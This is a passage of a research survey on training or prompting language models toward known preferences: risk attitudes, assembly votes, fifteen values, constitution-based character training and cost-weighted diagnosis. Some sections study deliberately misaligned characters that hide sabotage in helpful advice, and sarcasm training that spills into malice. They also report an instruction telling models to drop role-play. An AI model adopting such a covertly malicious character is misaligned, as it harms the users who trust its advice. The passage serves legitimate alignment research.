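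But this was an easy test. The test portfolios have expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, all within the training ranges of 2% to 26% and 10% to 80%. The loss also trained the model's logit gaps to match a formula, and the estimator fits that same formula to those gaps. If training converged at all, the estimator was bound to return something near the target. The result is therefore good evidence that training worked, but weak evidence that the estimator would find a preference the model had acquired some other way.

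### Consistency before and after

A value of b describes a model well only if the model's choices hang together. Buchanan and Foster check this with six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters.
- Reflexivity uses two identical portfolios, which should each get half the probability. The score is 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities, divided by their sum.
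- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity rules out circular preferences.
- Continuity starts with a portfolio that the model ranks below some reference and changes it gradually into one that the model ranks above it. Somewhere on the way, the model should be indifferent.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when the menu gains a portfolio worse than both. If the odds change by a factor f, the score is 2/(1 + f).

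| Test | Untrained Llama | Trained to b = 0.0001 | Trained to b = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Training clearly improved completeness and reflexivity. The untrained Llama split its probability roughly 58 to 42 between two identical portfolios, while the trained copies split it almost evenly. The training objective included extra terms that targeted some of this improvement, so the scores show that those terms worked, but not that a model becomes more coherent simply by acquiring a definite attitude to risk.

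Three scores fell. In the cautious copy, preferences formed a cycle in five of the 120 sets of three portfolios that could reveal one. In the nearly neutral copy, the model was not indifferent at any tested point on two of the gradual paths. This failure may be harmless, because the model could have switched rankings between the last tested point and the end of the path. Buchanan and Foster began a run at higher numerical precision to check whether rounding was the cause, but did not finish it.

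The drop in independence, from 0.920 to 0.800 in the cautious copy, looks the most serious. Under the formula, a score of 0.920 means that adding a useless third portfolio changes the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.800 means a factor of 1.5. However, the score depends on how strongly the model favours some portfolios over others. A model that gave every portfolio the same probability, as the untrained Llama nearly does, would score a perfect 1 on both independence and reflexivity because its odds would never change.

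Dividing by the scale corrects for this. By a rough calculation from the average scores, the third portfolio shifted the untrained Llama's comparison of the other two by about 4 units of utility, and the cautious copy's by about 0.6. One unit is worth roughly one percentage point of return. The cautious copy's valuations were therefore steadier than the original's, even though its probabilities moved more. Reflexivity improved even as the models became more decisive, so there is no decline to explain.

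An earlier version of the training is more concerning. It concentrated on matching the logit gaps and recovered both values of b to four decimal places. Yet the nearly neutral model scored only 0.355 on independence, which corresponds to a useless third option changing the odds by a factor of more than four. It also scored 0.606 on reflexivity. A researcher who looked only at the recovered b would have considered the model a success. For the cautious target, the newer training raised independence from 0.587 to 0.800 but lowered transitivity from 0.999 to 0.958.

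So a model whose choices between pairs give the correct coefficient may not apply the same preference to a menu of three. This matters for grading elicitation methods, because many of them ask a model to rank or choose among several options at once. Such a method could return a different b from the one estimated from pairs and still describe the model's behaviour accurately.

### Other wording, reasoning and other subjects

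Buchanan and Foster also varied the prompt, but only for the untrained models. One alternative drops the conversational sentences and lists each portfolio's figures in a compact format. Another keeps the sentences but swaps some of the words, for example "select" for "choose". Both use the same menus as the original prompt.

| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated b | Scale k | Probability of A on the example pair |
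|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 62% |
| Changed words | 0.0058 | 0.030 | 54% |
| Compact format | 0.00015 | 0.020 | 47% |

The compact format lowered the untrained Llama's b to 0.00015, with a standard error of about 0.0001, so by that measure the model was already at the nearly neutral target. The change in layout moved b further than the distance between the two targets. The effect looks smaller in the last column, which applies each row's estimates to the example pair. The model chooses almost at random under all three wordings, and when the scale is tiny, small changes in its choices produce large changes in b.

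Other models were steadier. Gemma 4 31B, whose scale is nearly forty times larger, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The trained copies of Llama are also much more decisive than the original, so they might hold their values under a new wording. But training used a single template and could have tied the new attitude to it. Nobody has reported the trained models' b under either alternative.

Reasoning before answering also made a large difference. When the untrained Llama explained its thinking before choosing, its estimated b fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 and its scale rose more than fourfold. Its bias toward the first option grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, enough to make a model pick the first of two equally good portfolios about 93% of the time. Three other models also became more biased toward one position when they reasoned, though in one the bias switched to the second option. Buchanan and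 Foster again tested only untrained models. They say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons, and they leave open whether that preference persists after longer deliberation.

They did not test the trained models outside portfolios either. As Buchanan and Foster point out, people's attitudes to risk differ between, say, investments and insurance, so there is no strong reason to expect a model's to be uniform. A copy of Llama that accepts a standard deviation of 45% for six more points of return might still recommend the safest medical treatment. Its b of 0.000087 therefore can't yet serve as ground truth for testing an elicitation method with questions about shutdown or medicine.

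### From economic games to cars and prices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested a trained preference in situations much further from its training questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to follow one of two utility functions. A "rational" agent maximizes its own payoff. A "moral" agent balances its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a consideration associated with Kant.

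Lu and colleagues solved economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, for each utility function and trained the model on the resulting strategies and the reasoning behind them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 7 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A rational agent that moves second defects whatever the other player did, since 10 beats 7 and 3 beats 0. The moral agent also gives weight to how much better everyone does if all cooperate, with 7 each, than if all defect, with 3 each.

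That reasoning distinguishes their method from Buchanan and Foster's, which trained Llama on numerical targets without explanations. Like goals in a system prompt, written justifications give a model something to repeat when asked what it values. They may also help a preference generalize, since an explanation can apply to situations that the examples don't mention.

Some of the trained behaviour carried over to dilemmas about self-driving cars, which neither agent had trained on. Both agents endorsed the car that saves the most lives. The rational agent became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, and the moral agent's answers stayed the same whoever the passengers were. GPT-4o without fine-tuning favoured other people over itself even when the personal stakes were high. Each agent differed from this original model in roughly the direction that the agent's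 utility function suggests.

A second test, in which two sellers repeatedly set prices, is harder to interpret. The benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. When the prompt emphasized competition, the rational agent charged the Nash price, GPT-4o without fine-tuning charged slightly more, and the moral agent charged well below it. When the prompt nudged the sellers toward collusion, all three charged more than the Nash price. GPT-4o came close to what a monopolist would charge, and the moral agent again charged the least.

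Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences may lead to more competitive behaviour, but the moral utility function would most naturally predict high prices. Price-setting between two sellers has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma in which a high price is the cooperative move. A seller who asks which price would be most profitable if both charged it will arrive at the monopoly price. An agent that had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for Kantian reasons should therefore charge more than the rational agent.

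Charging less makes sense for an agent that also cares about the buyers. The two-person games have no buyers, so this concern probably came from somewhere else. Training may have made the model more inclined to act on ideas of decency it already had, and this behavior may have happened to match the Kantian formula in the games. If so, the training examples instilled a character whose choices match the target preference in the cases the researchers checked but differ from it elsewhere.

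Buchanan and Foster's experiment could not have revealed a mismatch like this, because it covered only portfolios. Lu and colleagues' experiment could reveal it, but does not measure how far the agent is from its target. The trained Llama is the better choice for grading an elicitation method that asks about portfolios in the original wording, since an error of even a few per cent would show. The moral agent suits a coarser test, such as whether a method can distinguish it from the rational agent across several subjects, provided the grader does not assume that the formula still gives the right answer when the subject changes.

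Buchanan and Foster include the trained weights in their replication package, so another researcher could easily run some of the missing tests on Llama. These include running both copies on the compact format, letting them reason before they answer, and asking them how much they dislike risk. If the two copies' values of b stayed apart in all of these tests, the copies would be a much more useful standard than they are when tested on only one template.

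---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out Betley et al. (*Tell Me About Yourself*). According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked this paper as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address. The note adds that the copy supplied came from another address and that its use still needs your confirmation. I found no confirmation, so I used nothing from that copy and made Lu and colleagues the "tested widely" example in the contrast instead. If you clear the paper, the section will still need its data format, tests and numbers.

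## Training a model toward a broad set of values

Macbeth's five weights and Llama's risk aversion are precise targets, but most researchers who study AI preferences want to answer broader questions, such as whether a model cares about honesty or objects to being shut down. To test an elicitation method on those questions, they need a model whose values they know across many subjects. Nobody can reduce such values to a short list of weights, so the target has to come from another source.

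### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues took their training target from the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected members of the public meet to settle a contested question. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, each giving a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They made each person a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, then played each of the six people and voted for one of two outcomes, which ranged across the study from a national carbon tax to receiving a kayak.

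The share of the six who vote for outcome A is the target probability p. Fine-tuning minimizes the loss

L = -p log P(A) - (1 - p) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The loss is lowest when P(A) equals p, so after a four-to-two vote for A the model should choose A two-thirds of the time. Like Buchanan and Foster's training, this sets the strength of each preference as well as its direction. A four-to-two vote corresponds to a logit gap of 0.69 and a five-to-one vote to a gap of 1.61. A unanimous vote has no finite gap, so training on it keeps pushing the model toward certainty. A second term in the loss penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to protect its general abilities.

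Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions and tested it on another 2,550. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before fine-tuning and 90.6% after, so fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the disagreement. But the assembly's majority is a rather lenient test of an elicitation method, because a method that returned Llama's original preferences would still match the majority on nearly three-quarters of the questions.

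The held-out test questions were also close to the training questions because both drew on the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so a test question usually paired two outcomes that the model had already seen the assembly judge many times. A model that had learned a rough score for each outcome could pass this test without learning anything about the outlook behind the scores.

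Some of the remaining 9.4% may be noise in the votes. If 60% of the simulated public would prefer A, six random voters will still give B a majority about 18% of the time and tie about 28% of the time.

The main evidence for topics outside the training questions is a map of political values. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of models and simulated politicians for 150 US policy proposals and plotted both in two dimensions. They report that training visibly reduced the model's political bias, which they take as evidence of significant generalization. They do not give the size of the shift, and the training outcomes may also have included policies. They also influenced where the political centre fell by instructing the simulated Democratic citizens not to assume far-left views and the Republican ones not to assume moderate views.

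Another check used open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. Mazeika and colleagues describe this agreement as mostly preserved. Naming the exact top option is a strict criterion, but these low rates matter for anyone using the model as ground truth, because a method that infers preferences from open answers could often disagree with the model's forced-choice ranking and still describe the model's behaviour correctly.

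We also don't know how much of the target came from the citizens. They voted without discussion, and Llama 3.3 70B cast every vote. In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have similar utilities, so Llama's own preferences may have influenced the votes whatever profile it was given. Comparing these votes with the model's votes without a profile would help to separate its preferences from the citizens'.

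### Fifteen values from existing training data

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) starts from fifteen values, each named by a single word: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice, discretion, deception and violence.

Their training data came from four public collections of paired responses that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. A small Mistral model listed the values expressed in each response. To build the honesty set, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed honesty and marked that response as preferred, even if the original label favoured the other. They used DPO to train a separate model on each set, starting from each of eight models in three families. Some of these were finished chat models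 and others were base models, which have only learned to continue text.

To measure the result, they gave each model 6,360 writing requests about political issues and used the Mistral model to list the values in the responses. They compared training alone, a system prompt that asked for the value, and both together. The table gives the percentage of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the fifteen values.

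| Starting model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Nemo base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo chat | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2 chat | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

Training alone barely changed the chat models, and nearly all of the effect came from the prompt. Training had more effect on the base models, but the target value still appeared in only about a tenth of their responses until the researchers added the prompt.

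The averages combine very different rates for individual values. With both methods and the default DPO setting, justice appeared in about 50% of responses after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The writing requests probably explain part of this difference, since an essay on a political issue is more likely to involve justice than curiosity. Deception stayed below 10% and violence below 4% at every setting.

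The scoring is less reliable than these percentages suggest. Arora and colleagues had three people check 100 examples from each training set. On average, at least one of the three found the target value in 77% of the examples, but for empathy the figure was only 38%. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from a chatbot and so don't notice it. The Mistral model may also have been labelling something other than empathy. The same model chose the training examples and scored the results, so if it mistakes politeness for empathy, the researchers would train for politeness and then count it as empathy. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues for checking that a model can recognize a value in ordinary language before asking whether it follows that value. The same check makes sense for a scoring model.

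Models also expressed values other than the target. Those trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation, those for justice expressed fairness, and those for honesty expressed respect and transparency. When the target was deception, the chat models' five most common values were instead transparency, accountability, understanding, respect and justice. Arora and colleagues think the models' earlier safety training overrode the training toward deception. The lists rank values by how often they appear rather than by how much they increased. Understanding appears on most of them, so it may simply be common in chatbots' writing about politics.

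The models' behaviour also changed outside the essays. On 500 harmful requests, models given empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals. Models given deception or violence refused less often, and those given creativity less often still. All fifteen values led models to use more empathetic language and validate the user more. But the researchers measured refusals, and reported the detailed language results, with the system prompt in place. Since the prompt caused most of the change in the target value in chat models, it may also have caused many of these side effects.

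### Training in a written character

Companies use character training to give their chatbots traits and values that persist without a prompt. Lambert (2026) said in a lecture that it was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-authored, is the main open version and provides a complete method with code, data and trained models.

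The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements written by hand. Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions, including sarcastic, loving, mathematical and sycophantic ones. In the humorous constitution, the character is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. The misaligned character is a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answers a large set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO uses the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's as rejected, so the student learns to give in-character answers to ordinary prompts.

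After DPO, the student generates more training data about itself. It answers ten prompts a thousand times each and writes 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. One of the prompts asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values. In one such biography, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant expands its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The last training step is supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts.

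This last stage makes the model harder to use as ground truth. Plunkett and colleagues' main experiment trained models on purchases, but 10,000 of the training texts here are self-descriptions, so a model that describes its values well may just be reproducing those descriptions. The self-descriptions also add details that no researcher specified. Maiya and colleagues want these details because they make the character richer, but the constitution no longer fully describes what was trained into the model.

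To see what each model had learned, the researchers gave it a system prompt that named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then read the response and decided which trait the model had adopted. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to give every trait an Elo score. Elo ratings come from chess and use the same formula as the logit choice rule, and a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-rated trait.

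Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three student models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to the constitution, which Maiya and colleagues take as a sign that the models had learned its general intent as well as its explicit wording. However, the judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the chosen answers for DPO. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based scoring may introduce this kind of circularity.

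### Pressure to drop the character

An implanted outlook would be poor ground truth if a change of wording removed it. Maiya and colleagues tested for this by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that feels true to the model's real identity. They compared character training with a system prompt containing the character and with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. A separate classifier predicted which of the eleven characters had produced each response.

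The prompted characters often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the most recognizable characters on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

In a second test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more" with that ordinary assistant answer in its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each character's responses it identifies with the share of its guesses that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

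| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then self-generated texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A judge also found the trained characters' responses more coherent than the steered characters' responses in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. It found them more coherent than the prompted characters' responses in 89%, 93% and 57% of comparisons, respectively.

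These are good results for character training, but they show more about manner than about values. A classifier can recognize a poetic or sarcastic model from its style alone, whatever the model would choose in a dilemma. Maiya and colleagues describe the method as changing manner more than content. In their opening example, several differently trained Llamas all decline to help someone buy steroids, each in its own tone. The comparison with prompting is also somewhat uneven, because a prompted model that drops its character is obeying its latest instruction, while the trained model has no earlier instruction to set aside.

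*Side Effects of Character Training* put training and prompting in more direct conflict. It gave versions of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned a system prompt for one of the three characters, then measured how well the responses fitted each character's constitution. The trained character accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the responses were, but only 43% of the variation in how misaligned they were. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour. So researchers can't assume that all characters trained this way are equally hard to override with a prompt. The misaligned character, which safety researchers would most want an elicitation method to find, looks like one of the easiest to override.

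### When sarcasm brings malice with it

The same paper has the clearest numbers on spillover. It scored each of Maiya and colleagues' eleven trained versions of Qwen against all eleven constitutions, using a method from *EigenBench* (2025). Two models respond to a moral dilemma, and a third, the judge, reads the constitution and picks the response that fits it better. The method combines many such judgments, giving more weight to judges that score well, and converts the resulting scores to an Elo-style scale, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the original scores.

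| Model trained on | Scored against | Change from untrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 |

Training usually worked, with an average gain of 156 points on the constitution used for training. But the model trained on sarcasm also scored 140 points higher on misalignment, slightly more than the model deliberately trained to be misaligned. The sarcastic constitution contains no instructions to sabotage anything. Every model trained on a constitution other than goodness scored lower on goodness, including the one trained to be loving. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be about as good as this test can measure, so almost any further change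 made it worse.

The misalignment scores should be read with caution because the judges may have mistaken tone for intent. For example, if someone asks whether to cover up a mistake at work and the model replies, "Sure, because that always ends well," a judge that misses the sarcasm will read the reply as bad advice. The scoring method also assumes that models which fit a constitution well are good judges of it. According to the paper, this assumption may fail for misalignment, since a misaligned model may be a bad judge of anything.

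The coupling disappeared when Qwen was prompted to be sarcastic instead of trained to be. Judges read the prompted model's sarcasm as an obvious performance, while the trained model's sarcasm was quieter and closer to the veiled harm that the misaligned constitution describes. Prompting a model to be sarcastic is therefore a poor way to predict the effects of sarcasm training.

### Why values move together

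We would expect some spillover between values in any coherent outlook. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) close together and competing ones opposite each other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activity for each of these ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the directions, and the values clustered roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. If benevolence and universalism have similar directions inside the model, training that strengthens one will probably strengthen the other.

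Other links between values appear in models but not in people. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate sentences for morality and for other kinds of value, such as how grammatical they were or how much money was at stake. In several models, ratings for kinds of value that are essentially unrelated in human judgments correlated at 0.33 to 0.46. The models' moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly, so morality seems to affect their other judgments and not the reverse.

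How much training on one trait shifts another doesn't reliably predict the shift in the reverse direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested forecasts that assumed the two shifts would be equal. The forecasts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For instance, training a model to be spiteful changed its reasoning style far more than changing its reasoning style made it spiteful.

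Training more gently does not get around the problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models to show a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and elsewhere. Across many training settings, the two rates followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a is -1 and b is 1. A persona that appears 50% of the time in the trained domain will then appear 16% of the time elsewhere, and one that appears 84% of the time will appear 50% of the time elsewhere. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced spillover by weakening the trained behaviour too.

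Choosing which layers to train could change the slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers kept the behaviour strong in its own domain but spread it less to others. If the slope in the example above were 0.5, the persona at 84% would appear only 31% of the time elsewhere. However, models could hardly describe the preferences that Atkinson and colleagues trained into later layers, so limiting a value's spread this way might produce a model that fails every questionnaire about that value.

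### Scoring against a target given in words

A questionnaire that scores how much a model values honesty can't be checked against the models that Arora and colleagues trained and prompted for honesty, because no correct score exists for them. Honesty appeared in 25% of responses at the default DPO setting and in 59% when the researchers let training move the model further from its starting point. These figures come from essays on political issues and would be different for requests for medical advice. The instruction "be honest" doesn't specify how often a model should bring up honesty, or how much kindness it should give up for it.

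Maiya and colleagues' Elo scores rate about 150 traits, but they measure only the preferences the model learned, and the constitution doesn't assign a target score to any trait. The assembly gives a target for each pair of outcomes, which makes it the easiest of these constructions to score against, as long as the researcher focuses on the quarter of questions where the untrained model disagreed with it.

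A researcher can avoid some of the difficulty with a coarser test, using an elicitation method to match each of several trained models to its constitution. With eleven constitutions, guessing would succeed about one time in eleven. But even this test can mislead, as the sarcastic Qwen shows. If a method identifies that model as malicious, the answer is wrong according to the constitution but may accurately describe the model's behaviour. Measuring every trained model against every constitution beforehand, as *Side Effects of Character Training* did, would at least show which of the method's apparent errors might be correct.

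Researchers can also describe the character in words but choose a trait they can measure. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models on 594 descriptions of the ten Schwartz values, measured the effect with numerical survey answers, and then tested whether it carried over to behaviour outside the survey. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applied character training to risk aversion. It explains that this can generalize because a statement like "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a whole character, while a rule for a particular situation applies only to that situation. Gemma improved only after more than about two million tokens of such training.

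A constitution that includes "I am risk-averse" gives the direction of the preference but doesn't specify a value of b. But a researcher could estimate b from portfolio choices before and after training, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama, and then test whether a method that doesn't involve portfolios detects the change.

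## Stating a persona's goals in the system prompt

In Maiya and colleagues' character training, the teacher model needed only a system prompt to answer in character. A researcher who wants a model with known preferences can likewise use a prompt and skip the training. A prompt takes minutes to write, works on models that outsiders cannot fine-tune, and can specify different preferences for each conversation. However, it is harder to establish what the model does with the instruction.

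In 2023, the economist John Horton gave language-model agents social preferences, which concern what other people receive as well as oneself. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used prompted personas to test elicitation methods. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings look like valid email addresses, and then predicted each person's answers to new questions. To see whether they could replace the human participants, the researchers also had GPT-4 play the interviewees.

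For articles, each persona was a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For the moral questions, it was an ethical theory, as in "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics". For email addresses, it was a regular expression, a formal pattern that strings either match or don't. The interview methods that did better with personas generally also did better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona prompt may not capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning.

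These personas also differ in how much of the ground truth the prompt determines. The regular expression gives a right answer for every address, so anyone can check whether GPT-4 applied it correctly. A Kantian code doesn't determine whether a starving person may take a loaf that the baker would throw away, so GPT-4's answer probably depended partly on its native preferences. GPT-4 also conducted the interviews and made the predictions, so both sides of the conversation shared the same reading of Kant. This could make an interview look more informative than it was.

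### A household agent with seven weights

Numbers remove some of this vagueness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, put an agent in a simulated home with no task and gave it a persona consisting of seven weights. They adapted the values from Schwartz's theory: physiological security, environmental security, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (turning everyday activities into rituals). A weight of 0 means indifference and 1 a strong preference. The prompt lists the weights next to the agent's internal state, such as its hunger and energy, and the state of the objects around it. The agent should act so as to maximize

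ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

where each w is a weight and each ΔV on the right is the gain on one value over everything the agent does. Suppose playing with a toy adds 5 to hedonism and cleaning the kitchen adds 8 to stewardship. An agent with weights of 0.9 on hedonism and 0.2 on stewardship gets 4.5 from playing and 1.6 from cleaning, so it should play. With the two weights swapped, it gets 1.0 and 7.2, and should clean.

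The researchers' own agent, ValuePlanner, uses GPT-4.1 to propose a list of goals and then critique how well the list fits the value weights. A conventional planning program turns each goal into actions such as walking, lifting and wiping. The researchers compared ValuePlanner with four simpler designs. To test whether the agent's behavior reflected the persona, they had GPT-5 rank the seven values from a record of the agent's actions, then compared this ranking with the order of the weights.

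The score is a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for reversed ones. Seven values make 21 pairs, so a ranking with two pairs in the wrong order has an unweighted tau of (19 - 2)/21, or about 0.81.

| Agent design | Recovery of the value order | Value gained | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (chooses one goal at a time) | 0.81 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
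| Reflexion (plans once, repairs failures) | 0.76 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve (plans once) | 0.79 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| D2A (picks the best of three plans) | 0.75 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 0.80 | 17.1 | 16.1 |

The recovery scores are high and nearly the same for all five designs. With only ten scenarios (five personas, each starting in two different physical states) and standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.21, the differences between the scores mean little. But the value gained more than doubles from the weakest design to the strongest. Taken at face value, these results mean that an observer can tell what an agent is trying to achieve about equally well whether the agent is good or bad at achieving it, which would help anyone inferring preferences from behaviour.

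Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as a black box for this test, but GPT-5's instructions tell it to ignore "the explicit weight table" and rely on behaviour alone. GPT-5 would not need that instruction unless it could see such a table. The line may be left over from an earlier version of the prompt. If it isn't, a score of 0.8 could partly reflect copying, because a model told to ignore an answer may still use it.

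A study with human judges avoids this problem. Participants saw 16 records of ValuePlanner's behaviour but not the weights, and three people ranked the values for each record. Their rankings were clearly more accurate than random ones. So the personas affected conduct in a way people could recognize, although the study doesn't show how much of GPT-5's score came from conduct.

Some errors would remain even for an observer who never saw the table. Tidying a room serves both environmental security and stewardship, and gains on these two values rose together across thousands of the agent's goals. Watching an agent tidy therefore reveals little about which of the two weights is higher. An observer can also be misled by the agent's physical state. An exhausted agent with an achiever's weights correctly goes to bed before it starts work, but an observer who didn't know about the exhaustion could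 easily rank physiological security too high. Failed actions matter less, since ValuePlanner's execution failure rate was only about 3%.

A correct ranking also contains much less information than the weights. An agent with 0.9 on stewardship and 0.8 on hedonism ranks the two values the same way as one with 0.9 and 0.1, but the first will often stop cleaning to play. A researcher could use this construction to check whether a method gets an agent's priorities in the right order, but would need a different test for the trade-offs.

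### Telling a model what mistakes cost

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure trade-offs. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and let the models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

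A false alarm costs c_FP, a missed illness c_FN and a deferral c_D. If the model believes that the patient is ill with probability p, its expected costs are

- diagnosing the illness: (1 - p) × c_FP
- ruling it out: p × c_FN
- deferring: c_D

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. For a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, the average penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling the illness out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. In general, it should rule the illness out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9 instead, it should diagnose this patient. Researchers can therefore infer the penalties a model is acting on from the probabilities at which it switches decisions.

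To find those switching points, the researchers asked the model for its own estimate of p, separately from the decision. They then fitted a three-option version of the logit choice rule. As before, the choices determine the costs only relative to each other and to the noise, so the fit gives two ratios, c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP.

Next they put a set of costs into the prompt, collected new decisions and estimated the ratios again. They measured the movement on a logarithmic scale:

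progress = log(new ratio / original ratio) / log(instructed ratio / original ratio)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model reached the instructed ratio. For example, a model might originally treat a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, and then be instructed to treat the missed illness as four times as bad. A new ratio of 2 would score 0.5, a ratio of 8 would score 1.5 and a ratio of 0.5 would score -0.5. Yamin and colleagues count scores from 0.8 to 1.2 as on target, which in this example covers ratios from about 3.0 to 5.3.

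The ratios usually moved in the right direction but often missed the target. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed on target more often than any other model, though its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely to stop short of the target. DeepSeek's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot. Wrong-way movements were more common for the cost of a missed illness than for the cost of deferring.

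The researchers also checked how often a model's decision was the best one, given its own probability estimates and a set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model states when asked | Costs estimated from its uninstructed decisions | Costs estimated from its instructed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% |
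| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |

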